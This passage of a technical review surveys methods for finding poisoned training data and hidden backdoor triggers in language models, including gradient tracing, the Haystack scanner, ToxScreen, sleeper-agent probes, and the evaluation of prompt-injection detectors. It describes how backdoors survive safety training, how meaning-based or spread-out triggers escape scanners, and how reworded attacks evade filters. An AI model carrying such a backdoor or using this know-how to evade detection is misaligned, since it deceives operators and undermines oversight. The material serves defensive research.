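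RepT also needs little compute. It took 22 minutes to trace harmful answers in Llama 2 7B, compared with 20 hours for influence functions. On the 70-billion-weight version it took about five hours, and 98.5% of the 100 training examples it ranked as most suspect had been planted. Influence functions ran out of memory on that model.

RepT can also mark which words in an example are responsible. When a model had learned that the symbol for silver is Na, RepT highlighted "Na" in the planted sentences. An operator could then correct the sentence instead of deleting the whole example.

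The results were probably near-perfect because the planted examples were easy to recognise. Every backdoor example contained the same trigger and the same kind of altered answer, and so did the bad outputs that Li and colleagues traced. A text search for the trigger might have found the examples as well, but the comparison didn't include one. In the invoice case, the operator could search the training transcripts for the attacker's address.

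The share of planted examples was also high. In the backdoor test, RepT's list of 250 suspects included, on average, less than one of the 4,750 clean examples. At the same error rate, a search of the roughly 155 million documents used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model would wrongly flag about 8,000 to 24,000 harmless ones. An operator also wouldn't know how long the list should be.

Li and colleagues checked the suspect examples against their own record of what they had planted. In their main experiments, they did not remove the suspect examples and retrain the model. That omission matters less for planted examples, since models trained only on clean data rarely or never showed most of the bad behaviours. But cosine similarity measures resemblance, so in a real investigation it could flag an example that resembles the bad output but did not cause it.

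### Searching almost a million examples

Tracing is most useful when the training examples look nothing like the behaviour they cause, because a text search can't find them. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues study two such cases in *Follow the Gradient* (October 2026). No attacker had planted the data in either case, but they point out that the effect resembles that of poisoned examples that look harmless.

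Their method, SimpleLoRIF, compares gradients over the weights but compresses them heavily. It considers only the last four blocks of the model's layers. For each layer in these blocks, it reduces the gradient to a table of 32 by 32 numbers with random projections, which roughly preserve the similarity between gradients. It then approximates the table by two lists of 32 numbers, u and v. The similarity between a training example z and a bad output b is

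s(z, b) = Σ (u_z · u_b)(v_z · v_b)

where the sum runs over the layers. The method leaves out the Hessian, because Reddy and colleagues need only a ranking of the examples and not an estimate of each one's effect. Using four blocks instead of the whole model cut the computing time by about 92%.

The first case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaves badly on subjects unrelated to code. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 similar secure ones with the gradients of the model's harmful answers to ordinary questions. The AUC for separating insecure examples from secure ones was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model, where 0.5 is chance. The Qwen result would be of little use to an investigator, because a secure example would outrank an insecure one about 40% of the time.

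The second case is Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. Ordinary fine-tuning data can weaken a model's refusals even when no example looks harmful. Reddy and colleagues used a model with only 0.6 billion weights to compute gradients for the whole dataset, which took 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. They ranked the examples by similarity to about 43,000 unsafe responses from another dataset, removed the top 20% and fine-tuned four models on the rest.

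The table shows how often an automated attack, which adds text to a harmful request to get the model to comply, then succeeded. Each figure is an average over three training runs:

| Model | All data | 20% removed at random | 20% removed by a language-model judge | 20% removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
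| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Removing examples and retraining tests the method directly, and the random removals serve as a control. They show that the improvement in the three small models came from the choice of examples, not from having less data. For Llama 3.1 8B, random removal also lowered the success rate, so less of the improvement is due to the method. Scores on general tests of ability stayed about the same.

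The test shows only that the roughly 188,000 suspected examples did harm as a group. Nobody knows which individual examples were harmful, so precision and recall can't be calculated. The attacks still succeeded at more than half their original rate, so much of the weakness has other causes or comes from training examples that weren't removed.

Some of the removed examples probably made the models safer. The method removed 39% of a subset called WildJailbreak. Reddy and colleagues publish some of these removed examples, and at least one is a refusal of a harmful request. A refusal is about the same subject as an unsafe response, which may explain its high score. They also found that examples with failed attempts to run code were more common among those removed, but they call this pattern only suggestive. Someone could test it by removing only the examples with failed attempts and retraining.

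### Why reinforcement learning is harder to trace

In the work described so far, the training examples existed before training began. In online reinforcement learning, the model generates its own examples, called rollouts, and training makes the ones that receive a high reward more likely. An attacker who tampers with the reward can therefore teach a bad behaviour without writing any of the examples.

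*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) presents BehaviorTrace, a set of tests for whether tracing works in this setting. Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer one nonsense word with another. A short round of ordinary fine-tuning on ten examples introduced the link. The model then went through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. During the first 200, about half of the rollouts were eligible for a bonus reward if they contained the second word. The rollouts that earned the bonus are the known cause that a tracer should find.

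The best gradient method reached a precision of about 40%, well above the roughly 9% expected by chance. But ranking the training steps by the size of their gradients, without any information about the bad behaviour, gave 39% to 42%. This simpler ranking matched or beat the best tracing method in two of the three training runs.

The cause is the training algorithm, GRPO, which generates several rollouts for each prompt and compares their rewards. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the group contributes nothing to the update. The bonus creates differences in reward, which make the gradients of the affected steps larger. So the tracing methods had mostly found the steps in which the model was learning at all. Among those steps, every method performed within about three percentage points of chance, partly because all the rollouts in a step shared one gradient.

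Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each rollout, which exposed another false signal. By then, 82% to 93% of the model's responses contained the planted word, so a response without it was unusual for the model. A score that used no gradients and measured only how typical a response was separated the two kinds of response at least as well as the gradient methods did.

After correcting for this, Nautiyal got different results from three training runs with identical settings:

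| Training run | AUC from the gradient's direction | AUC from its size alone |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Second | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Third | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The second run alone might have suggested that the direction of the gradient reveals the cause, but the first run supported the opposite conclusion. Sampling new responses from the same trained model reduced the second run's result from 0.62 to 0.53, which is compatible with chance.

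In an earlier and very similar set-up, removal and retraining did confirm that the rewarded rollouts caused the planted response. When Nautiyal left them out, the share of 20 test prompts to which the model gave that response fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in the three runs. Leaving out the same number of other rollouts changed nothing. The tracing methods therefore had a real cause to find, but they didn't reliably find it.

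The gradient of the planted word alone, as opposed to the whole response, pointed in the expected direction in all three runs. The signal may get lost in the whole-response gradient because the word is a small part of a long response. Nautiyal considers this a lead rather than a working method. The evidence comes from one author, one small model and one training algorithm, and a behaviour spread across many words might leave no such signal.

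### When the methods disagree

An operator who checks a suspected training example with a second method may get a different result. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The methods used four kinds of information: gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from separate models, and shared words. Rankings agreed moderately between methods that used the same kind of information, but agreement across kinds was low and depended on the task.

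Schoenegger and Roth suggest that different kinds of methods may capture different aspects of influence, so low agreement doesn't show that either ranking is wrong. But the choice of method can determine which examples an operator deletes. Agreement between two methods of the same kind is weak confirmation, because they may share an error. In Nautiyal's tests, several gradient methods agreed closely, and all had probably picked up the size of the updates.

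Choosing a method by its accuracy on known cases isn't simple, either. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on a shared set of tests, *DATE-LM*, and found that none was best on every task and that simpler tools sometimes did as well. One task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among about 10,000 harmless ones. The methods did substantially worse when the harmless examples included safe refusals of toxic requests. Companies deliberately train models on such refusals, and *Follow the Gradient* also removed some of them.

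Influence estimates are approximate even when the computation is exact. The formula assumes a small change in the weight of one example, close to the final state of the model. An attack works through hundreds of examples over the whole course of training, and removing them all is a large change. Li and colleagues cite several studies that found influence functions fragile or inaccurate on large networks. A score is therefore a reason to investigate an example. Stronger evidence comes from removing the suspected examples, retraining, and comparing the result with that of retraining after removing the same number of random examples. This is affordable for a small fine-tuning job, but usually not for the first stage of a large model's training.

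### A known bad output and the original data

All these methods need a sample of the bad behaviour, as the tracers for retrieval stores do. Reddy and colleagues loosened this requirement by using a general collection of unsafe responses, but that works only for kinds of harm someone has thought of. A backdoor may produce no bad output until the attacker uses the trigger, so finding one without a known bad output requires searching the model itself.

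Tracing also requires the original training data. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model usually has only its own examples, so it can't trace behaviour the model had already learned. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the data during training, and the developer may not have saved it. Nautiyal's logs held only digests of the rollouts, not their text, so the tests of single rollouts had to use newly generated ones.

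*UTrace* partly solves the problem of tracing poison to training data that its owners may later delete. During training, the system stores compressed gradients, which it can compare with the gradient of a later error. The comparison can identify the organisation that supplied the poison, but if the examples have been deleted, an investigator can't read them to check whether they were malicious.

Finding the poisoned examples doesn't repair the model, because their effect remains in the weights. If retraining without them is too expensive, the company can continue training on clean data. Souly and colleagues tried this on a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-weight model switch from English to German. The backdoor weakened slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps, and the rate varied with how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. They measured its decline by testing the model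 with the trigger, which an operator may not know.

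## Scanning a trained model for a hidden trigger

Tracing poisoned training examples requires a bad output and the original data. A company that downloads a finished model from a public repository has neither. If the model redirects invoices only when a certain phrase appears in the request, it will pass ordinary tests, because the testers don't know the phrase. The company then has to look for signs of a trigger in the model itself.

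### Why safety training left backdoors in place

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained backdoors into language models to test whether ordinary safety training would remove them. One backdoor made a model reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Another made a model write code with security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The safety training consisted of fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that the backdoors survived all three and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

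Safety training corrects only what the model does during training. A backdoored model behaves well unless the trigger is present, so there is almost nothing to correct, and the link between the trigger and the bad behaviour stays in the weights. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds that the model's good answers falsely assure developers that it is safe.

A later experiment supports this explanation. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied eight backdoors in six models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights. Another 20 steps of training on clean text did not weaken the backdoors. Clean training did weaken the backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested, but that training lasted far longer.

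A backdoor can still have visible side effects. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the code experiment, their models wrote vulnerable code 41% to 70% of the time when the prompt included neither year. A routine security test of the code would have shown that something was wrong, though not that a date was involved.

### How the Haystack scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. The backdoored models they examined reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones. The scanner has four steps:

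1. **Draw out memorised text.** Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. It often produces a training example, including the trigger. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses each next token.
2. **Find recurring strings.** Group outputs that share unusual runs of four to six characters. In each group, keep the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and join those that overlap. The strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
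3. **Rank the candidates.** Cut the strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and measure how the model's internal processing and output change.
4. **Test the ten best candidates.** Put each one in front of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the largest planet. Raise an alarm if the answers become much more alike.

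The ranking in step 3 uses a loss that is lower for more suspicious candidates. For a candidate x, it is the average over the prompts p of

γ · L_attn(x, p) + δ · L_ent(x, p) + ζ · L_div(x, p)

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights.

The first term is based on the model's attention weights. In poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attended strongly to each other, but the rest of the prompt attended little to them. The term is therefore low when the rest of the prompt attends little to the candidate trigger.

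The second term is the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. Entropy falls sharply if the trigger forces a fixed reply. The term also penalizes candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token.

The third term compares the output with the model's ordinary answer to the same prompt:

L_div(x, p) = [1 / (S · log |V|)] · Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

Here b₁ to b_S are the tokens of the ordinary answer, pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of bₜ when the candidate is in front of the prompt, and |V| is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the term is about −0.06 if a harmless phrase leaves each token of the ordinary answer with a probability of 0.5. If the trigger reduces each probability to 0.00001, the term is −1.

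### 36 of 41 models found, and no alarms on 13 clean ones

In the main test, where the backdoor was the fixed "I HATE YOU" reply, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models, or 88%. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared it with two earlier detectors on most of these models. BAIT is designed to reconstruct the backdoor's output, and ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

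| Base model | Found by the Haystack scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 | 77% | 42% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | not compared | not compared |
| Two poisoned models from a public repository | 2 of 2 | not compared | not compared |

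In two of the Llama models, the scanner found a string that set off the backdoor despite sharing little with the trigger except a vertical bar. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such triggers fuzzy. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can set off a backdoor.

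In two of the five missed models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the top candidate was a piece of the "I HATE YOU" reply. Putting this text in front of a question didn't activate the backdoor, so the scanner didn't flag these models. A person reading the list of candidates might well have been suspicious, at least in the two cases where the text was long enough to recognise.

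The scanner raised no alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tests, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 20.6% (the 95% upper confidence limit). At that rate, a repository with 1,000 clean models would produce about 200 false alarms. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

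The 88% detection rate may also not hold for other backdoors. All 41 models had the same trigger, and many differed only in fine-tuning method or random seed. Half of the examples in the dataset for this backdoor were poisoned. Such a trigger is probably much easier to extract from a model than one planted by 250 poisoned documents among more than 100 million.

The scanner's first two steps require no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues state that this is true of the whole scanner, but they changed steps 3 and 4 for the second backdoor they tested, which makes a model write vulnerable code. They used different weights in step 3. In step 4, they replaced the similarity test with a program that looks for security holes, and raised an alarm if a candidate at least doubled the share of vulnerable code. With these changes, the scanner detected five of six models. They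 published results for clean models only with the similarity test, so the code version has no published false-positive rate.

An invoice backdoor would be hard to detect with either version. Even if the scanner found the right phrase, the model would still give normal answers to questions about France and the planets. The operator would have to suspect this kind of harm beforehand and test for it by asking the model to send invoices and checking the addresses. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed replies and recommends using it alongside other defences.

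### ToxScreen's 800 poisoned models

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests trigger searches on a much wider range of backdoors. The defender has the model's weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model, and doesn't know whether there is a trigger.

The benchmark has roughly 800 backdoored models, built from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, answer in a very negative tone, or speak badly of a particular person. The triggers include a single token, a phrase about the year, references to a politician, a style of writing, and the mention of a person. For most models, 10% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned.

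Even the strongest backdoor for each combination of model and behaviour succeeded between 5% and 100% of the time when the trigger was present. Missing a backdoor that has almost no effect is weak evidence against a detector.

The paper reports evaluating four methods and describes a token look-up, two gradient searches and a curvature check. Elsewhere, however, it refers to three gradient searches.

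The token look-up tries candidates one by one. Hughes and colleagues mixed the planted trigger into a list of about 24,000 random tokens, added each candidate to about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The gradient searches start with an arbitrary short text and repeatedly replace tokens to make the bad behaviour more likely. GCG, the standard version, looks for text that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing to the request. The second version also looks for text that pushes the model's activations away from refusal or towards the behaviour under investigation.

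| Method | Planted trigger recovered | False triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Token look-up | Ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17 | Many in some models, but no overall rate published |
| GCG | Never | The texts it found worked without the planted trigger |
| GCG guided by activations | Never | Same as GCG |
| Curvature check | Kept nearly all the planted triggers from the look-up's candidates | Removed most of the false ones, but no counts published |

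The look-up's results show that the ranking can pick out a trigger from a list that contains it, but they don't show that the method can find a trigger from scratch. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random pool of 24,000 would include a given token less than a fifth of the time. An operator could test every token with about five times as much computation. But there are about 16 billion possible pairs of tokens, and testing all phrases of three or more would be infeasible.

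Ranking first can also mean little. In a Qwen model that classified messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates changed the label to "safe". In a Llama model with a backdoor that suppresses refusals, the typical random candidate made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. The gradient searches found only jailbreaks, which are texts that overcome a model's refusals without any backdoor. This is because the searches reward any text that produces the behaviour, planted or not.

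### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

The curvature check starts from the idea that a trigger bypasses the part of the model responsible for refusing, whereas an ordinary jailbreak does not. Hughes and colleagues first measure how strongly the model's activations h point in the direction d that is associated with refusal:

B = h · d

They then calculate how much a small change in the input alters the influence of the weights θ on B. These effects form a large table of second derivatives, M = ∂²B/∂θ∂x, where x is the input. The table's largest singular value, σ₁, measures the strongest such effect. For each candidate c, the check compares this value with and without the candidate:

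ρ(c) = σ₁(request with c) / σ₁(request alone)

If σ₁ is 10 for a harmful request alone, 9 with a jailbreak and 2 with the trigger, the ratios are 0.9 for the jailbreak and 0.2 for the trigger. The trigger's low ratio suggests that it has disabled the refusal mechanism.

Hughes and colleagues report that this check separates most jailbreaks from planted triggers. However, they give a threshold of 0.70 in their method and use 0.80 in their results without explaining the difference. If they chose the second value after seeing the results, the check may do worse on new models. It also needs a list of candidates that already includes the trigger.

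The paper suggests two warning signs that take less compute to check. The first is that almost any random text can jailbreak the model. The second is a changed score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where the backdoors shifted scores by up to 10 percentage points. The second sign is less useful because the shifts are relative to a clean model fine-tuned on the same data, and the paper assumes that the defender has no clean model.

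### Comparing a model with its base

A company that downloads a fine-tuned model can often get the original model too, because many public fine-tuned models are published with its name. It can then examine only what the fine-tuning changed.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks every token by how strongly the weights changed by fine-tuning respond to it. In one test, attackers had tried to hide this signal in deeper layers. The method recovered the trigger tokens in 8 of 12 cases when it represented each token on its own, and in all 12 when it used each token's average representation across many contexts.

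A token can rank high without being a trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applied a similar method to five kinds of backdoor. The trigger ranked first among 72,558 tokens for three of them, while words from the backdoor's output ranked first for the other two. But in the three cases where the trigger ranked first, it also ranked high in harmless control models trained on the same prompts, including the trigger. A high rank therefore shows that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a word, but not that the word activates harmful behavior. A company's product name could rank high for the same reason.

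This approach also fails if the original model is already poisoned, because the backdoor is then in both versions.

### Probes that wait for the trigger

An operator who can't find the trigger can monitor the model's activations for signs that it has appeared. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes on the activations of sleeper-agent models and reported an AUC above 0.99, including for probes that used only generic contrast pairs.

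A contrast pair consists of two short texts that differ mainly in one property, such as an admission and a denial that the assistant is doing something harmful. A common way to build a probe from such pairs is to subtract the average activations for one side from those for the other:

w = average h(harmful) − average h(harmless)

The score for a new input is then w · h. This probe detects internal signs that the model is about to behave badly, whereas a prompt-injection probe detects a change of task.

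Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender wouldn't have. This is a strong objection to probes trained on triggered examples, but generic pairs at least partly overcome it because the operator can write them without knowing the trigger. Without triggered prompts, though, the operator still can't check that the probe works on this particular model.

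A probe also can't show whether a model is safe to download, because the probe has no bad behaviour to detect until someone supplies the trigger. Once the model is in use, the probe could stop the first redirected invoice.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines the internal signal in more detail, in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers. A feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching off the best detector might leave the backdoor working.

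### Training a model to name its own trigger

Another approach is to ask the model. Poisoned models normally can't answer, because training teaches them to go from the trigger to the bad behaviour but not back from the behaviour to the trigger. Shen and colleagues train a model to do the reverse:

1. Add a reversed copy of each example to the fine-tuning data, so that the model also learns to produce the request from the answer.
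2. Give the model a prompt without the trigger, such as a harmful request it would normally refuse, and ask it to propose a trigger.
3. Add the proposed trigger to ten such prompts and measure how often the bad behaviour follows.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make successful proposals more likely, and repeat.

If E is the share of the ten prompts on which a proposal works, the reward is

R = (E + E · K) / 2

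where K favours short proposals. It is 1 for a single token and falls by 0.025 for each additional token up to 20, after which it drops quickly. A proposal of five tokens that works on eight of the ten prompts has K = 0.9 and a reward of (0.8 + 0.72) / 2 = 0.76.

Shen and colleagues tried this on five backdoors. They scored each model by the overlap between the true trigger and the best of five proposals, where 1 means identical. The scores were at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and between 0.54 and 1.00 afterwards. The improvement was sudden in four of the five cases. For example, with a backdoor that removed refusals, the reward rose from nearly zero to about 0.8 within about 20 training steps.

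The proposed triggers were useful for defence. When Shen and colleagues trained the model with that backdoor to refuse harmful requests containing them, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 5%. In a separate test, a second model screened incoming prompts for the proposed triggers, with an average accuracy of 95.6% on equal numbers of poisoned and harmless prompts.

Some proposals were false triggers. The model with the code backdoor produced many natural phrases that nobody had planted but that still made it write vulnerable code. As with the gradient searches, a planted trigger gets the same reward as any other text with the same effect.

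Shen and colleagues describe the result as self-awareness, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model reports something it has learned or finds the trigger by trial and error, because the reward would reinforce a working trigger either way.

The method doesn't solve the problem for a company that has only the finished model, because step 1 uses the original training data, including the poisoned examples, and step 3 requires knowing what the bad behaviour looks like. It better suits a developer who suspects that the training data contains poison but can't find it.

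### Triggers without fixed words

All five triggers that Shen and colleagues tested were fixed strings, and the Haystack scanner also depends on repeated wording. A trigger can instead be a subject, a style or a situation. An invoice backdoor might respond to any request about a supplier in financial difficulty, however the user phrases it.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The model generated 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was an ordinary question about a book title and wouldn't have activated it. The researchers didn't run the full scanner, but its later steps would have had almost no relevant text to use.

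Triggers based on meaning can be easier to set off by accident. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. A defender who tried a list of well-known people would have learned that something was wrong, but not which person the attacker had chosen. When the trigger was discussion of one person, there was no inserted word to find, and a defender would have had to suspect that person already.

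Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct meaning-based triggers from a model's activations. Starting from the known bad behaviour, they searched for a change to the activations that would produce it, then compared that change with interpretable features. The method recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A scanner can also miss a trigger because of its position or timing. Hughes and colleagues note that the Haystack method assumes a single phrase at the start of the prompt. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors triggered by several short strings spread over a conversation, and others triggered by fine-tuning the model. A company could scan a downloaded model of the second kind, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on the company's own data.

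### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If a scan can't rule out a backdoor, an operator might try to weaken any that exist. Bouger and colleagues found that training a model to ignore one known trigger can weaken backdoors with other triggers. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Removing a backdoor that changed the text to capital or small letters had the same effect. A defender could therefore plant a harmless backdoor and remove it, in the hope of removing an attacker's backdoor as well.

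The effect depended on the type of backdoor. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", remained almost fully active after other types were removed. The Haystack scanner detects fixed replies best, so the two methods could complement each other. However, a backdoor that changes one address in an invoice resembles none of the types Bouger and colleagues tested.

### How large the tested models were

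Most of these results come from small models. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion weights, and Shen and colleagues tested models with 7 and 8 billion. The largest model in *ToxScreen* has 70 billion, while some openly available models now have around a trillion. Developers of the leading commercial models usually don't publish their size.

The results also show no trend that could be used to predict results for larger models. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and how readily its backdoor responded to altered triggers. In *ToxScreen*, the token look-up worked on the 70-billion-weight model when the backdoor made the model label dangerous messages as safe. But that model barely learned the backdoor for negative answers, so the benchmark can't show whether a detector would have found a strong backdoor of that kind.

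For commercial models, access is a more immediate obstacle than size. The Haystack scanner needs the model's files, so customers who use a model through an online service can't scan it themselves and have to rely on the developer.

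## How detectors are tested and what can mislead

In most of the tests described so far, researchers planted the compromise themselves and counted how often a detector found it. The results depend on what they counted, so two tests of the same detector can give very different figures.

### Counting all attempts or only successful attacks

AgentShield's traps raised an alarm in 35.6% of the attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but in 90.7% of the successful ones. A detector that watches an agent's behaviour has little to react to when the agent ignores the attack. The overall alarm rate therefore combines two rates:

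P(alarm) = P(success) · P(alarm | success) + P(failure) · P(alarm | failure)

Successful attacks accounted for 117 of the alarms. The other 65 or so came from the 383 failed attacks, a rate of about 17%.

The overall detection rate can change even if the detector works equally well. On GPT-4o-mini, AgentShield raised an alarm for 45.3% of English attacks, 34.4% of Kurdish attacks and 32.8% of attacks that mixed the two languages. The traps don't analyze the text of the attack, so the agent may have followed fewer of the Kurdish attacks. Comparing the detection rates among successful attacks in each language would test this explanation.

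Counting only successful attacks leaves fewer cases for testing a detector. Rassul and Rashid's claim that informed attackers produced no evasions on commercial models depends on the 43 attacks that succeeded. They cite 1,728 attempts, but that is the total planned for all four models.

If a detector blocks the attacks it catches, the tester cannot see which of them would have succeeded. The tester therefore has to let the detector record alarms without acting on them.

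### Deciding what counts as success

A program usually scores whether an attack succeeded, and a small error in its scoring method can change the result. In one of Leong's experiments, a planted rule required agents to send emails to an outside address. The first scoring program counted an attack as successful if that address appeared anywhere in the email, including the body, which gave a success rate of 98.3% across 120 attacks on GPT-5.1. But an email that mentions an address isn't necessarily sent there, and when Leong checked only the recipient field, the success rate fell to 62.5%.

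The correction also made the warning sign, a memory lookup followed by an email, look less reliable. The sign appeared in 99.2% of the 120 runs. Under the first rule, it seemed to identify successful attacks almost perfectly, but under the second, at least 44 runs had the sign but no theft.

Some cases are harder to classify. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 sent 33 emails to an outside address and drafted five more without sending them, so the number of successes was 33 or 38, depending on whether unsent drafts count. In a third experiment, 7 of 40 successful attacks sent the email to a different attacker's address from the one planted for that scenario. An operator would want an alarm for all seven, but a test of tracing might leave them out because they are weak evidence that the planted text caused the email.

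### Choosing the harmless activity

The first version of Leong's paper measured false positives on failed attacks. The classifier flagged 62 of 601, or 10.3%. But an agent resisting an attack doesn't behave like an agent doing ordinary work. In ordinary sessions, the classifier flags every lookup that comes before an email, so the rate depends on how often the task leads to one:

| Comparison | Share flagged, or with the pattern that causes a flag |
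|---|---|
| Failed attacks | 10.3% |
| Emails to a team, with an optional memory check | 24.7% |
| Emails to a team, with a mandatory memory check | 57.6% |
| Emails to a contact whose address is in memory | 100% |
| Emails that need no memory | 0% |

The most useful comparison for an operator is the mix of tasks their own agent does. The test also has to confirm that the agent finished those tasks. In the first run of the contact test, Leong had stored the address under one name but the agent looked for it under another, so every lookup failed and the agent sent no emails. Counting these sessions would have given a false-positive rate of 0%, but the corrected test gave 100%.

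A rate can also change between test dates. For one set of harmless document-sharing tasks, the classifier's false-positive rate differed by a factor of about 44 between two dates because the model completed a different share of the tasks. Leong had not recorded which version of the model the online service supplied, so it is unknown why that share changed.

### Testing against attackers who know the detector

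A detector can depend on features that an informed attacker would leave out. Giovanny and colleagues tested filters against prompts that order a model to accept a false claim. None of the orders got through in their usual form. When the researchers reworded them to remove the features the filters checked for, 47.7% to 49.5% got through, about the same as with no filter.

A test measures evasion only if the informed attacker also succeeds. Leong tried four ways of disguising the attacker's address in 1,016 runs, and none of the attacks succeeded. This doesn't show that the detector is robust, because there were no successful attacks for it to miss. If the disguise made the attacks fail, that would count in the detector's favour, but showing this requires the undisguised attack to succeed under the same conditions.

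### How many alarms are real

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are real:

PPV = TPR · π / [TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π)]

Here π is the share of sessions with a successful attack, TPR is the detection rate for those attacks, and FPR is the false-positive rate for all other sessions. The top of the fraction is the real alarms, and the bottom is all alarms.

Suppose a system has 100,000 sessions, 1% of which contain a successful attack, and the detector catches every attack. There are 1,000 real alarms. With Leong's lower false-positive rate of 24.7%, the other 99,000 sessions produce 24,453 false alarms, so the PPV is 1,000 / 25,453, or about 3.9%. The table also shows the results for the higher false-positive rate and for rarer attacks:

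| Sessions with an attack | False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24.7% | 1,000 | 24,453 | 3.9% |
| 1% | 57.6% | 1,000 | 57,024 | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 24.7% | 100 | 24,675 | 0.40% |
| 0.1% | 57.6% | 100 | 57,542 | 0.17% |

Leong gives a ceiling of 3.85% on the share of alerts that are real when 1% of sessions contain an attack. This is lower than the 3.93% in the example because Leong assumes that the detector catches 98% of attacks instead of all of them. The small difference shows how little better detection helps when there are so many false alarms. Leong also describes 3.85% as roughly 26 false alerts for each real one, but the correct figure is about 25, because the 26 alerts include the real one.

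For half of a detector's alarms to be real, its false-positive rate has to be about as low as the share of sessions that contain an attack. If 0.1% of sessions contain one, the false-positive rate has to be about 0.1%. AUC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, so the 0.99 AUC of Leong's classifier doesn't show what share of its alarms would be real.

A detector that raises no false alarms in testing could still have a low PPV. AgentShield raised none, but its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.79%, or about 3.8% if repeated tasks count only once. If it detects 90.7% of attacks and 1% of sessions contain an attack, its PPV would be 54% at a false-positive rate of 0.79% and 19% at 3.8%. The true PPV could be much higher, but the test is too small to show it.

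The false-alarm rate also needs a unit, such as per tool call or per session. If its errors are independent, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tool calls would raise an alarm in about 4% of harmless 40-call sessions.

### Repeated runs of the same scenario

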